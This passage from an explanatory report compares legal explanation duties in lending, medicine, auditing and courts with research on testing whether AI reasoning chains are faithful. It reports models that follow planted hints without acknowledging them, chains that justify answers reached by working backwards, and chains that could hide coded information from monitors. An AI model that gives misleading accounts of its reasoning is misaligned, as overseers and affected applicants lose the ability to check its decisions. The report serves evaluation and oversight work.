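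The FDA recommended in 2022 guidance that developers explain in plain language what method the software uses, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommended that the software flag missing or unusual patient data. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the independent review condition is in the statute, so guidance cannot remove it.

Even an unfaithful chain can largely meet this condition if the doctor can check the answer independently, as with the stroke-risk score. The condition is harder to meet for a choice such as whether to operate. A chain that lists only the arguments for surgery does not show the doctor the basis for the model's recommendation. The FDA's recommendations about methods and data would help here because they concern the software as a whole, which a chain about a single patient cannot describe.

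Software that fails the condition is not illegal. It loses this exemption, and the FDA can regulate it as a device.

### Banks and their models

US bank regulators focus mostly on how well a model works across many decisions. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies jointly issued their current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 version on April 17, 2026. It recommends that banks test models before using them, compare predictions with later outcomes, and have independent experts challenge the results. If a model's theory is hard to evaluate, a bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The same principles apply to vendor models whose code is secret.

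A lender could follow all of this without learning why its model refused a particular applicant. But it would have a fair chance of noticing that the model refused too many good borrowers from one area, which no reviewer would learn from reading reasoning chains one at a time.

But a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so the guidance does not cover the models that write reasoning chains. Even for the models it does cover, the guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that generative AI is still subject to the general risk management that regulators expect of banks. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC),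 which supervises national banks, had named "lack of explainability" as a challenge. The regulators planned to ask the industry for information before going further.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that does cover such systems, including those that make credit decisions. The OCC uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may consider how explainable a system is and how much human review it gets, but the framework adds no requirements and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

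The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk to fair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The OCC could point out that Regulation B already requires accurate reasons, but this requirement does little for applicants if nobody tests the reasons.

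Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has finalized Guideline E-23, which explicitly covers AI models and takes effect on May 1, 2027. It requires institutions to manage risk by documenting, reviewing and monitoring their models, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes the guideline as a deadline for banks and insurers to prove how their AI makes decisions, which sounds like a demand for causes rather than risk management. A bank could include reasoning chains in its documentation, but they would not replace the review.

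### What an experienced auditor must be able to follow

AS 1215, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audit documentation, requires an audit file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. The international standard, ISA 230, has a similar requirement.

This standard requires both a record of the work and a basis for the conclusion that a reviewer can check. Suppose an AI system concludes that a company's revenue figure is sound and writes that it matched 200 invoices to bank receipts. If it did match them, and the evidence supports the conclusion, the auditor's file could meet the standard even if the model had reached its conclusion before writing its explanation. If it matched only 50, the file would misstate the procedures performed. A reviewer would be able to see this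 from the log of the system's actions, but not from the reasoning chain.

AS 1215 also requires auditors to keep any information they find that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant issue. A model asked to defend its answer is unlikely to mention such evidence. An audit firm that files only the model's justification may therefore break the rule, even if every sentence in it is true.

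### Judges' reasons

Courts expect judges to explain their decisions but rarely ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones. In US federal civil trials without a jury, Rule 52 requires the judge to state the facts found and the legal conclusions separately. The European Court of Human Rights treats adequate reasons as part of a fair trial, though judges need not answer every argument in detail. Reasons let the losing side understand the judgment and appeal. An appeal court then examines whether the reasons support the result. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court assumed that nobody may question a judge about the thinking behind a decision.

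The same court has been less tolerant of government agencies. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the US census. The Commerce Department said it needed the data to enforce voting rights law. The justices held that the evidence could reasonably support adding the question, but they still sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared contrived. This is close to the problem of a sound but unfaithful chain. The justices could detect the contrived reason only because the case record included evidence of how officials had reached their decision, and a reviewer who has only the chain has no such evidence.

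Recent rules on the use of AI by judges do not require judges to disclose a model's reasoning. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, says that they are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and don't generally have to describe their preparatory work. California's Rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy that includes reasonable steps to verify its output. A judge who used a model's draft would have to make sure that the law and facts were right, but would not have to find out why the model produced a draft favoring one side.

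### Can an empty explanation satisfy these rights?

Some scholars think companies can satisfy the European rights with explanations that are technically accurate but useless to the person who gets them. SmarterArticles collects several such criticisms from 2026. A legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. Shanklin and colleagues cite a related worry, that explanations produced after the fact are ambiguous enough for companies to choose ones that are difficult to contest. The 4-point example shows how easily that could happen.

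The Court of Justice requires that people be able to understand and challenge a decision, which rules out the emptiest explanations. An explanation doesn't need to prove that the decision was wrong. An applicant who learns that a debt counted heavily can check the figure without the lender's software. Shanklin and colleagues add that the purpose of a notice narrows the choice of method, as it did with the comparison to applicants near the passing score. Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to focus on explaining decisions and to use what is distinctive about language models, according to *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*.

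These replies work for an applicant who is told the real factor, but not for one who gets a clear, specific and false explanation, because the applicant can't tell it from a true one. The wording of Regulation B and of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is already strict enough, and the difficulty is proving a violation. The critics' objections apply more strongly to Article 86, since a lender might satisfy it without identifying the cause at all.

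The table below assumes a chain whose steps are all true and support the decision, but which omits the factor that decided it.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | What it requires | Could the chain satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B: in force, though the CFPB has withdrawn its circulars on algorithms | Cause: the principal factors that the lender actually considered or scored | No |
| Colorado's AI law: from January 1, 2027 | Record: use of AI and the data behind a refusal, with a chance to correct it | Possibly, if the lender also shows the data |
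| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22: in force | Cause: the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | No |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive: applies since November 20, 2026 | Cause: the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, with human review on request | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 to 14: Parliament and Council backed postponement to December 2027 | Record and reviewable basis: logs, and output that people can interpret and override | Not alone, and it could mislead the overseer |
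| EU AI Act, Article 86: start date open to argument | Unclear: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Possibly, on a lenient reading |
| US exemption for clinical decision support: in force | Reviewable basis: enough for a health professional to review the recommendation independently | Often, if the stated reasons settle the question |
| US model-risk guidance: current, not enforceable, excludes generative AI | Reviewable basis: testing and documentation of the whole model | No, because it is no substitute for testing |
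| Canada's Guideline E-23: from May 1, 2027 | Reviewable basis: documentation, review and monitoring in proportion to risk | Only as part of the documentation |
| Audit documentation, AS 1215 and ISA 230: in force | Record and reviewable basis: work that an experienced outside auditor can follow | Yes, if the work took place and the file includes any contrary evidence found |
| Judges' duty to give reasons: in force | Reviewable basis: reasons that support the judgment and allow an appeal | Usually, if the judge verifies and adopts them |

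## How can one test whether a chain reflects the decision?

Regulation B forbids lenders to give applicants a false reason, but someone first has to discover that the reason is false. Reading the chain may not reveal this, as the postcode example showed. Nobody can compare the chain with the reasoning it is meant to report either, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, nobody can observe that reasoning directly.

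Researchers run experiments to test whether a chain reflects the decision. If an applicant's debts caused a refusal, for example, changing those debts should change the decision, and a tester can check whether it does. The four main methods are to edit the chain, change a fact in the case, add a hint to the question, and examine the model's internal computation. They catch different faults, so a chain can pass one test and fail another.

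### Editing the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced most of the chain-editing tests that researchers still use in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They altered chains that a large Anthropic model had written when answering multiple-choice questions from eight collections. They gathered 100 chains per question, most of them three to six sentences long.

The simplest test is to cut a chain off partway and make the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three probably made no difference. In one study, cutting the chain changed the answer in less than 10% of trials on three sets of school science questions, and in more than 60% on algebra problems.

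Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's chains. In one problem, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the 24% figure, so on this problem the model relied on its chain even when the chain contradicted the question.

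Two more tests checked whether the chain helped in ways other than through its stated reasoning. A model might encode information in its choice of words, so the researchers had another model reword the chains. Accuracy barely changed. The chain might also help only by giving the model more computing time, so they replaced it with rows of dots, which did not help at all. This second result may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models with suitable training solved more problems when they could write meaningless filler first.

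Models also differed in how much their answers depended on the chain. On seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. A lender that tests its model and then upgrades to a stronger one would have to test the new one too.

In the loan case, a tester could change the debts in step 2 from $1,400 to $400 and let the model write the rest of the chain. If the model then calculates payments of 22.5% of income and approves the loan, the decision depended on that step.

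If the model still refuses, one possible reason is that it noticed the $1,400 in the file and went back to that figure. If it writes the correction down, the refusal doesn't count against the chain. But models sometimes correct errors silently. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses 13 without comment.

The edited step may also have been redundant. If the tester deletes step 2, the $1,900 in step 3 still includes the old debts. Models can also have several internal routes to an answer, so one takes over when another fails. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". An unchanged answer after one deletion is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the step. A fairer test changes every step that carries the same information.

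A changed answer can mislead too. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited chain may be text the model would never have written, which alone could make the model behave unpredictably. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of their planted mistakes plausible, so up to 20% may have been implausible. As a control, the tester can make edits of similar size that preserve the meaning. If those change the answer nearly as often, the tester has learned little about whether the answer depends on what the step says.

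*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a version that appears stricter. The model rewrites its explanation, with as few changes as possible, so that it supports a different answer. It then answers the question again in a new session, given the rewritten explanation. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows any explanation it is given would change its answer every time, even if something else had produced its original answer. The test therefore shows that an explanation can influence the model's answer, but not that the original explanation did.

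### Changing the facts of the case

A lender that can't edit its model's chain can test it with a counterfactual edit, which changes a detail in the applicant's file. If the model treats two applicants differently and they differ only in their debts, then the debts caused the difference, and a faithful chain should include them as a reason.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's explanation helps predict its answers in similar cases. A model might be asked whether a patient has heart disease, for example, and give an answer with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, is given the case and the answer and predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient. It then predicts again with the explanation added. The researchers run the first model on the similar patient to check both predictions. An explanation that reveals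 how the model decides should make the predictions more accurate.

The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the result is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. The explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the errors. A model's own explanation helped more than one by a different model that gave the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that explanations contain some information about how models decide that an intelligent outsider could not guess.

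Explanations can also be badly wrong. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, killing the men.

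The paired cases came from real records and differed in at most two features. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which uses the same collections, gives the example of two diabetes patients, identical except that one has a higher genetic risk. Real records help because invented edits often create impossible cases. If a tester lowers the debts on line 19 of the loan file but leaves a bank statement showing the old repayments, the model may react to the contradiction. Changing only one fact at a time can miss effects that depend on other facts, since a postcode might matter only for applicants close to the 40% limit.

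The second case also has to be close to the first. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the model is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, its answer depends on the weight of a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. If a predictor guessed that answer wrong, the error wouldn't show whether the explanation was faithful.

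Testers also find only the effects of facts they think to change. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the two people being compared differed in education, and 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. A tester who changed only those three facts, to look for hidden discrimination, would have missed the factors that the models explained worst.

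### Two hundred loan files

In a hypothetical test, a lender collects 200 refused applications in which debts alone pushed payments over the 40% cap. A tester lowers the debts throughout each file so that the applicant qualifies, then runs the model again. For each file, the tester records whether the chain includes the new debt figure and whether the decision changes.

| | Decision changes | Decision stays the same |
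|---|---|---|
| Chain registers the edit | 90 | 30 |
| Chain does not register the edit | 40 | 40 |

The decision changes in 130 of 200 files, an answer-change rate of 65%, and the chain reflects the edit in 120, or 60%. In 70 files, more than a third, only the chain or only the decision responds to the edit, so the similar overall rates don't show that the two respond together.

In the 90 files, the chain gives the new figure and the model approves the loan. This would happen if the chain were faithful, but also if the model decided straight from the file and then wrote a chain to match. To tell these two cases apart, the tester could edit the debts in the chain and leave the file unchanged.

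In the 30 files, the chain includes the lower debts, but the model still refuses. The postcode may have been deciding these cases from the start. Or the chain may now contain a different reason, such as a short employment history that was already in the file. The tester can check that reason by changing the employment history next.

The 40 files in which only the decision changes should worry an auditor most. Lowering the debts turned a refusal into an approval, yet the chain still contains the old figure of $1,400 or is about something else. Unless the decision changed by chance, the lower debts affected it and the chain omits this.

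In the remaining 40 files, nothing changes. These decisions are wrong, because the applicants now qualify, but the chains may still be faithful, and the table can't show whether they are. If the model misread line 19 and wrote down the old figure, the chain accurately records the model's mistake, but it is unfaithful if the model ignored the debts and refused because of the postcode.

Some of the decisions would have changed without any edit. A model's output is partly random, so the same file can get a different decision on a second run. The tester therefore needs to run the original files again, unchanged, as a baseline. If 10% of the decisions change on the repeat run, chance would explain about 8 of the 40 changed decisions among the 80 files whose chains didn't reflect the edit, leaving 32 to explain. If half of the decisions change, chance could explain all 40, and they would no longer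 be evidence of an undisclosed factor.

This calculation assumes that the model's decisions vary no more on those 80 files than on the rest. It is safer to run both versions of every file several times and compare how often the model approves each. Repeat runs also show how much the chains vary when the file stays the same, since a model may mention the debts in one chain and omit them from the next.

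Some edits should not change the decision. If the tester lowers the debts from $1,400 to $1,350, payments are still 46.25% of income, so the chain should give the new figure and the decision should stay the same. A changed chain with an unchanged decision was a warning sign in the first test, so the tester has to write down the correct outcome of each edit before running it. A new postcode should not change the decision either. If it turns refusals into approvals more often than repeat runs without the edit do, the tester has found the undisclosed factor.

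### Planting a hint

A hint test is a kind of counterfactual edit. The tester adds a cue that suggests a particular answer but is not a valid reason for it. If the answer changes to match the cue, a faithful chain would have to mention the cue.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). Prompts at the time often included a few solved examples. The researchers reordered the answer options in these examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains justified the wrong answers in detail without mentioning the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models used a hint in the question after writing that they saw none.

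Most hint tests now work like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Check how many of those chains acknowledge the hint.

Among the answers that a hint changes, the acknowledgement rate is the share whose chains acknowledge the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and 10 of those 40 chains acknowledge it, the rate is 25%.

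Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor signs of faithfulness.

Newer models acknowledge hints more often, but their rates vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions for each. Hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7%. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that presented the answer as stolen from an answer key, but only 35.5% of those that presented it as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

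DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and different grading may explain the gap, so the higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. Counting only answers that moved to the hinted option removes many of these changes, but not all.

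For professional users, the most important result is that the acknowledgement appeared far more often in the chains than in the final answers. Young searched for words such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. A lender that sees only the numbered reasons in the answer could miss a factor stated in the hidden chain.

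An acknowledgement rate also doesn't measure how often the model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher rate than Seed-1.6-Flash, at 68.3% against 39.7%, but hints changed 1,308 of its answers, compared with 612 of Seed's. Qwen therefore left about 415 of these hints unacknowledged, and Seed about 369. A lender should probably care more about this total than about the rate.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests lose their value as models improve, because a model that ignores the hints leaves nothing to score. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness. Anthropic has since begun to publish scores for unfaithful thinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that, by these scores, the problem persists but is less severe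 in Anthropic's more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's chains are less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. OpenAI also found that Astra is much better at controlling what it writes in its chain. A model would probably need this ability to mislead a reader deliberately, though having it doesn't make a model's chains unfaithful.

### Who decides whether a chain acknowledged the hint?

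Researchers grade reasoning chains with software because there are too many to read by hand. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 chains in three ways. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged a hint. When a panel of three language models also judged the chains the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, judged that it did in 69.7% of the chains.

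The gap was widest for the professor hint, at 97.3% from the search and panel against 53.9% from Claude. The search and panel passed 883 chains that Claude failed, and only 2 chains went the other way. A chain might begin "the professor says C, but let me work it out", and then reach C through a bad calculation. It mentions the hint but presents the calculation as the reason. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends on the definition, and Young had no human labels to settle it. The choice of grader also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 under one grader and seventh under the other.

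A lender testing for postcodes would face the same choice. A chain that copies out the applicant's address contains the postcode but doesn't identify it as a reason for the refusal. The stricter definition suits an adverse action notice better because the notice must give those reasons.

### Do hint tests exaggerate the problem?

Zaman and Srivastava think a chain can influence the answer even if it leaves out a hint the model used. When they ran hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint failed to mention it. In one of several further tests on those chains, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of these chains had influenced the answer.

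They also measured how the hint influenced the answer. The model wrote one chain for each question with the hint and one without it, and they then paired each prompt with the other prompt's chain. Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability when the model sees the plain question and its original chain. If adding the hint to the question while keeping that chain raises the probability to 40%, the hint has a direct effect of 30 percentage points. If the model instead sees the plain question with the chain it wrote under the hint, and the probability rises to 35%, the hint has an indirect effect of 25 percentage points through the chain.

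With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. So the chains did influence the answers. A lending model could behave in the same way. It might read an unclear payslip as $3,000 for an applicant from one postcode and $4,000 for an applicant from another, and then decide by arithmetic. The decision would follow from the written steps, which the postcode had determined.

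If a chain is merely incomplete, another attempt might mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore had the models write many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention it. For one model and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. But a result that high doesn't mean that any single chain is likely to mention the hint. If each chain had only a 13% chance of doing so, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 89% of the time. With two less conspicuous hints, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention for the small models.

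Their grader was also weak. They report that only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint really did, and that it identified only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint. They repeated the dots test on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion, which partly reduces the concern about the grader's errors.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is dangerous. They add that the tests can also understate it, because a chain that mentions the hint may still leave out other factors or include steps that did not affect the decision. For an auditor looking for undisclosed factors, the omission itself matters, and hint tests measure it directly. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment also suggests an easy precaution: having the model write a dozen chains for the same file and looking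 for reasons that appear in only one or two.

### Looking inside the model

The remaining tests examine the lists of numbers that the model computes as it works. One use of these tests is to check whether the model reaches its decision early. A researcher runs the model on many loan files and saves these numbers at several points, such as before the chain begins and after each step. The researcher then trains a simple program, called a probe, to predict the final decision from the saved numbers, and tries it on new files. If the probe can predict a refusal from the numbers saved before the chain begins, the model may already have reached that decision.

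But being able to predict a decision early doesn't mean the model has already made it. The income and debts are in the file from the start, so a probe might learn to predict the result of the arithmetic before the model has done it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues that illustrates the difference between information a model contains and information it uses. They trained one probe to find the correct answer to a question and another to find the answer the model would choose. The two could disagree, which means a model can contain the right answer and still give a different one.

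Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out what it uses. They can copy internal numbers from a run that ended in approval into a run that would end in refusal, and see whether the decision changes to approval. Zaman and Srivastava used a method that retrains a model to forget one step of its chain. If the model then gives a different answer without writing any chain, the forgotten step reflected something it had relied on. For one small model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained such a step, though none of those chains mentioned the hint.

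Tracing a model's internal computation can show that its chain justifies an answer it already had. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out several steps ending in 4, which would have looked like ordinary working to a reader. The researchers traced its computation and found that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

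Barez and colleagues note that detailed tracing takes a lot of resources. Probes take fewer but show only correlations, and changing a model's internal numbers can have side effects unrelated to the step being tested.

A bank that rents GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 cannot see the model's internal numbers or raw chain, but it can change the facts in its files, plant hints and check the reasons it receives. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains and to publish results from several kinds of test, since no single kind catches every fault. For example, hint tests would not detect a code hidden in the chain's wording, but rewording the chain might. As of October 2026, they found no leading developer that published results from such a range of tests.

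Published scores would still describe a model's chains in general, but Shen and colleagues argue that a user needs to know about one particular chain. They compared eleven methods for judging individual chains. The methods had more difficulty with questions that require specialist knowledge and with more advanced models, which is discouraging for hospitals and law firms. For a single refused applicant, the lender would do better to run that applicant's own file many times, with and without each change.

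## What have tests of medical reasoning chains found?

Most tests of medical reasoning chains use multiple-choice exam questions, because each has a known answer and software can mark thousands of them. Models often give the same answer after a tester changes the patient's details, removes a fact that the chain cites or alters the chain itself, and many follow a misleading hint without mentioning it. An unchanged answer doesn't always count against the chain, because it is sometimes correct and several of these tests can't distinguish a model that ignored a fact from one that had enough other evidence.

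### Changing the patient

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They gave 14 models 200 questions from each of four collections, made 30 kinds of edit to the questions or the chains, and collected about 364,000 outputs. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, some trained on medical text. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

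One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which made the question about a different disease. The model chose acetazolamide again. That may still be the best of the four options, because doctors have also used the drug for chronic mountain sickness, but the model's new chain still discussed the acute form.

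Xu and colleagues sorted such cases by whether the chain reflected the edit and whether the answer changed, as in the table of 200 loan files. They counted 10,615 cases across the 11 open models, covering edits that changed the patient's age or sex, changed the severity of a condition, or negated a finding, such as "reports fever" becoming "does not report fever". In 72.9% of these cases, the chain did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. In 16.6%, the answer changed but the chain did not reflect the edit. In the remaining 10.5%, the chain reflected the edit, but the answer usually stayed the same.

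The 72.9% doesn't cover the three commercial models, because the researchers stored only their answers. It also averages results ranging from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B. BioMistral and one other model wrote chains of about 21 words, which left little room to mention anything. Without those two, the figure is 68.5%. Edits showed up in Meditron's chains 21.9% of the time, the highest rate of any of the 11 models. But its 25.6% is low mainly because its answers kept changing for no stated reason. It answered only 24% of questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

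The software searched the chain for the new word, so it could have missed a paraphrase. But when a language model judged the chains by their meaning, the overall figure was 74.3%.

### When the same answer is right

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of them, neither clinician thought the correct answer had clearly changed, but that figure includes questions rated ambiguous. The stricter clinician rated 38.1% ambiguous, and both were sure the answer was the same for 60.4%. The sample also included questions to which the researchers had only added an irrelevant sentence. Even so, most of the edits behind the 72.9% probably didn't change the correct answer, so the models were often right to keep their old one.

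Xu and colleagues think a faithful chain should mention a clinical change even if the answer stays the same. This seems too strict for many exam questions. A doctor explaining why a drug prevents altitude sickness doesn't need to give the patient's age. A model could also process the new age, correctly conclude that it makes no difference, and leave it out of the chain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their word search can't detect this. Judging by how often each kind of edit fitted a question, roughly three in five edits changed age or sex, the details whose omission is easiest to excuse.

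Some edits also produced implausible patients. The software changed any age between 18 and 60 to 5, 12, 75 or 85, so a middle-aged smoker could become a five-year-old with the same history. To change a patient's sex, it swapped words such as "man" and "woman" but left pronouns unchanged. One clinician considered 54.8% of the edited questions fully valid, and the other considered 36.5% fully valid.

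The 16.6% of cases in which only the answer changed look more worrying. Edits changed the answer in 19.5% of cases overall, and the chain reflected the edit in only about 15% of those. The models ran with randomness switched off, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain these changes. The two clinicians reviewed 75 of the changed answers, and both judged 10 to be harmful.

But these models also changed their answers when the researchers began a question with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a cousin's recent travels. In eight of the nine open models without special reasoning training, this changed the answer more often than any of the three kinds of clinical edit did. Many of the unexplained changes may therefore come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than a hidden influence of age or symptoms. A doctor shouldn't rely on a model this unstable either, but better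 reasoning chains wouldn't fix the instability.

A clearer test would use edits that should change the answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a benchmark with such edits, MamaBench, which has 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. In each pair, a single detail changes the correct diagnosis. Models sometimes keep the diagnosis that fitted the unedited case. MamaBench scores only answers, but a tester could use the same pairs to check whether chains mention the deciding detail, since leaving it out would be hard to justify.

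### Changing the chain

Xu and colleagues also edited the chains without changing the questions. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that the chains don't drive the answers.

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning chain, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Cutting Mistral-7B's chains short changed 30% of its answers, yet its average accuracy under the chain edits was 1.7 points higher than before. The result is more convincing for the two strongest general models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, because no kind of chain edit except cutting the chain short changed more than 6% of their answers.

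The edits were also mild. One changed a number in the chain by a few units. Another inserted a remark unrelated to medicine, such as "recall that the order of operations applies here". None replaced a clinical finding with its opposite, and the model could always reread the original question.

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) showed two medical models radiology images with yes-or-no questions and let them write a reasoning chain. They then changed one clinical detail in the chain, such as whether a mass was present or which side it was on, so that the chain implied a different answer. When the model had to answer straight after the edited chain, LLaVA-Med followed the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%, which shows that the chains could affect the answer.

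The result depended on how the researchers presented the edit. When they gave LLaVA-Med the same altered text as outside evidence, it followed only 33.3% of the edits. A tester using only that method would have concluded that the model mostly ignores such reasoning. MedGemma's figure fell much less, to 55.9%. As with other tests that edit chains, even the higher figures don't prove that the original chains were faithful.

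In Xu and colleagues' test of nine open models, median accuracy was 0.4 points lower with a chain than with a direct answer. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) similarly reports that asking for a chain often made answers about medical images worse. So these models don't seem to need a written chain to do well on such questions. But this is weak evidence that chains have no effect. Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 points when it had to write one, which suggests that writing the chain made its answers worse.

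### Decorative or unfaithful?

Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it doesn't cause the final answer. They call a chain unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did cause the answer.

Suppose a model reads that a baby has silver hair and repeated infections, and immediately settles on Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. It then writes a reasoning chain saying that these two findings point to the diagnosis. The chain is decorative, because deleting it would not change the diagnosis, but it does give the findings the model used. If the model had copied the diagnosis from a referral letter, the same chain would be decorative and unfaithful. A doctor could use the chain to check the diagnosis in either case, but only in the first would it show what the model had relied on.

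Xu and colleagues concede that they tested only whether chains are decorative, not whether they mislead anyone. Some of their wording implies a broader conclusion, since they call the 72.9% their primary measure of faithfulness. Researchers also disagree about whether the distinction matters. Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if its written steps affect the answer, so they would count both chains about the baby as unfaithful. The first could count as faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

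### Removing the evidence that a chain cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection modeled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "redacted" and asked the question again. The answer changed after 10% to 12% of these removals, depending on the model.

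The researchers removed a phrase from the case and the model then started its reasoning again, so they never edited the reasoning itself. But Afolabi and colleagues describe this as removing reasoning steps, and Jiang and colleagues repeat that description in their review.

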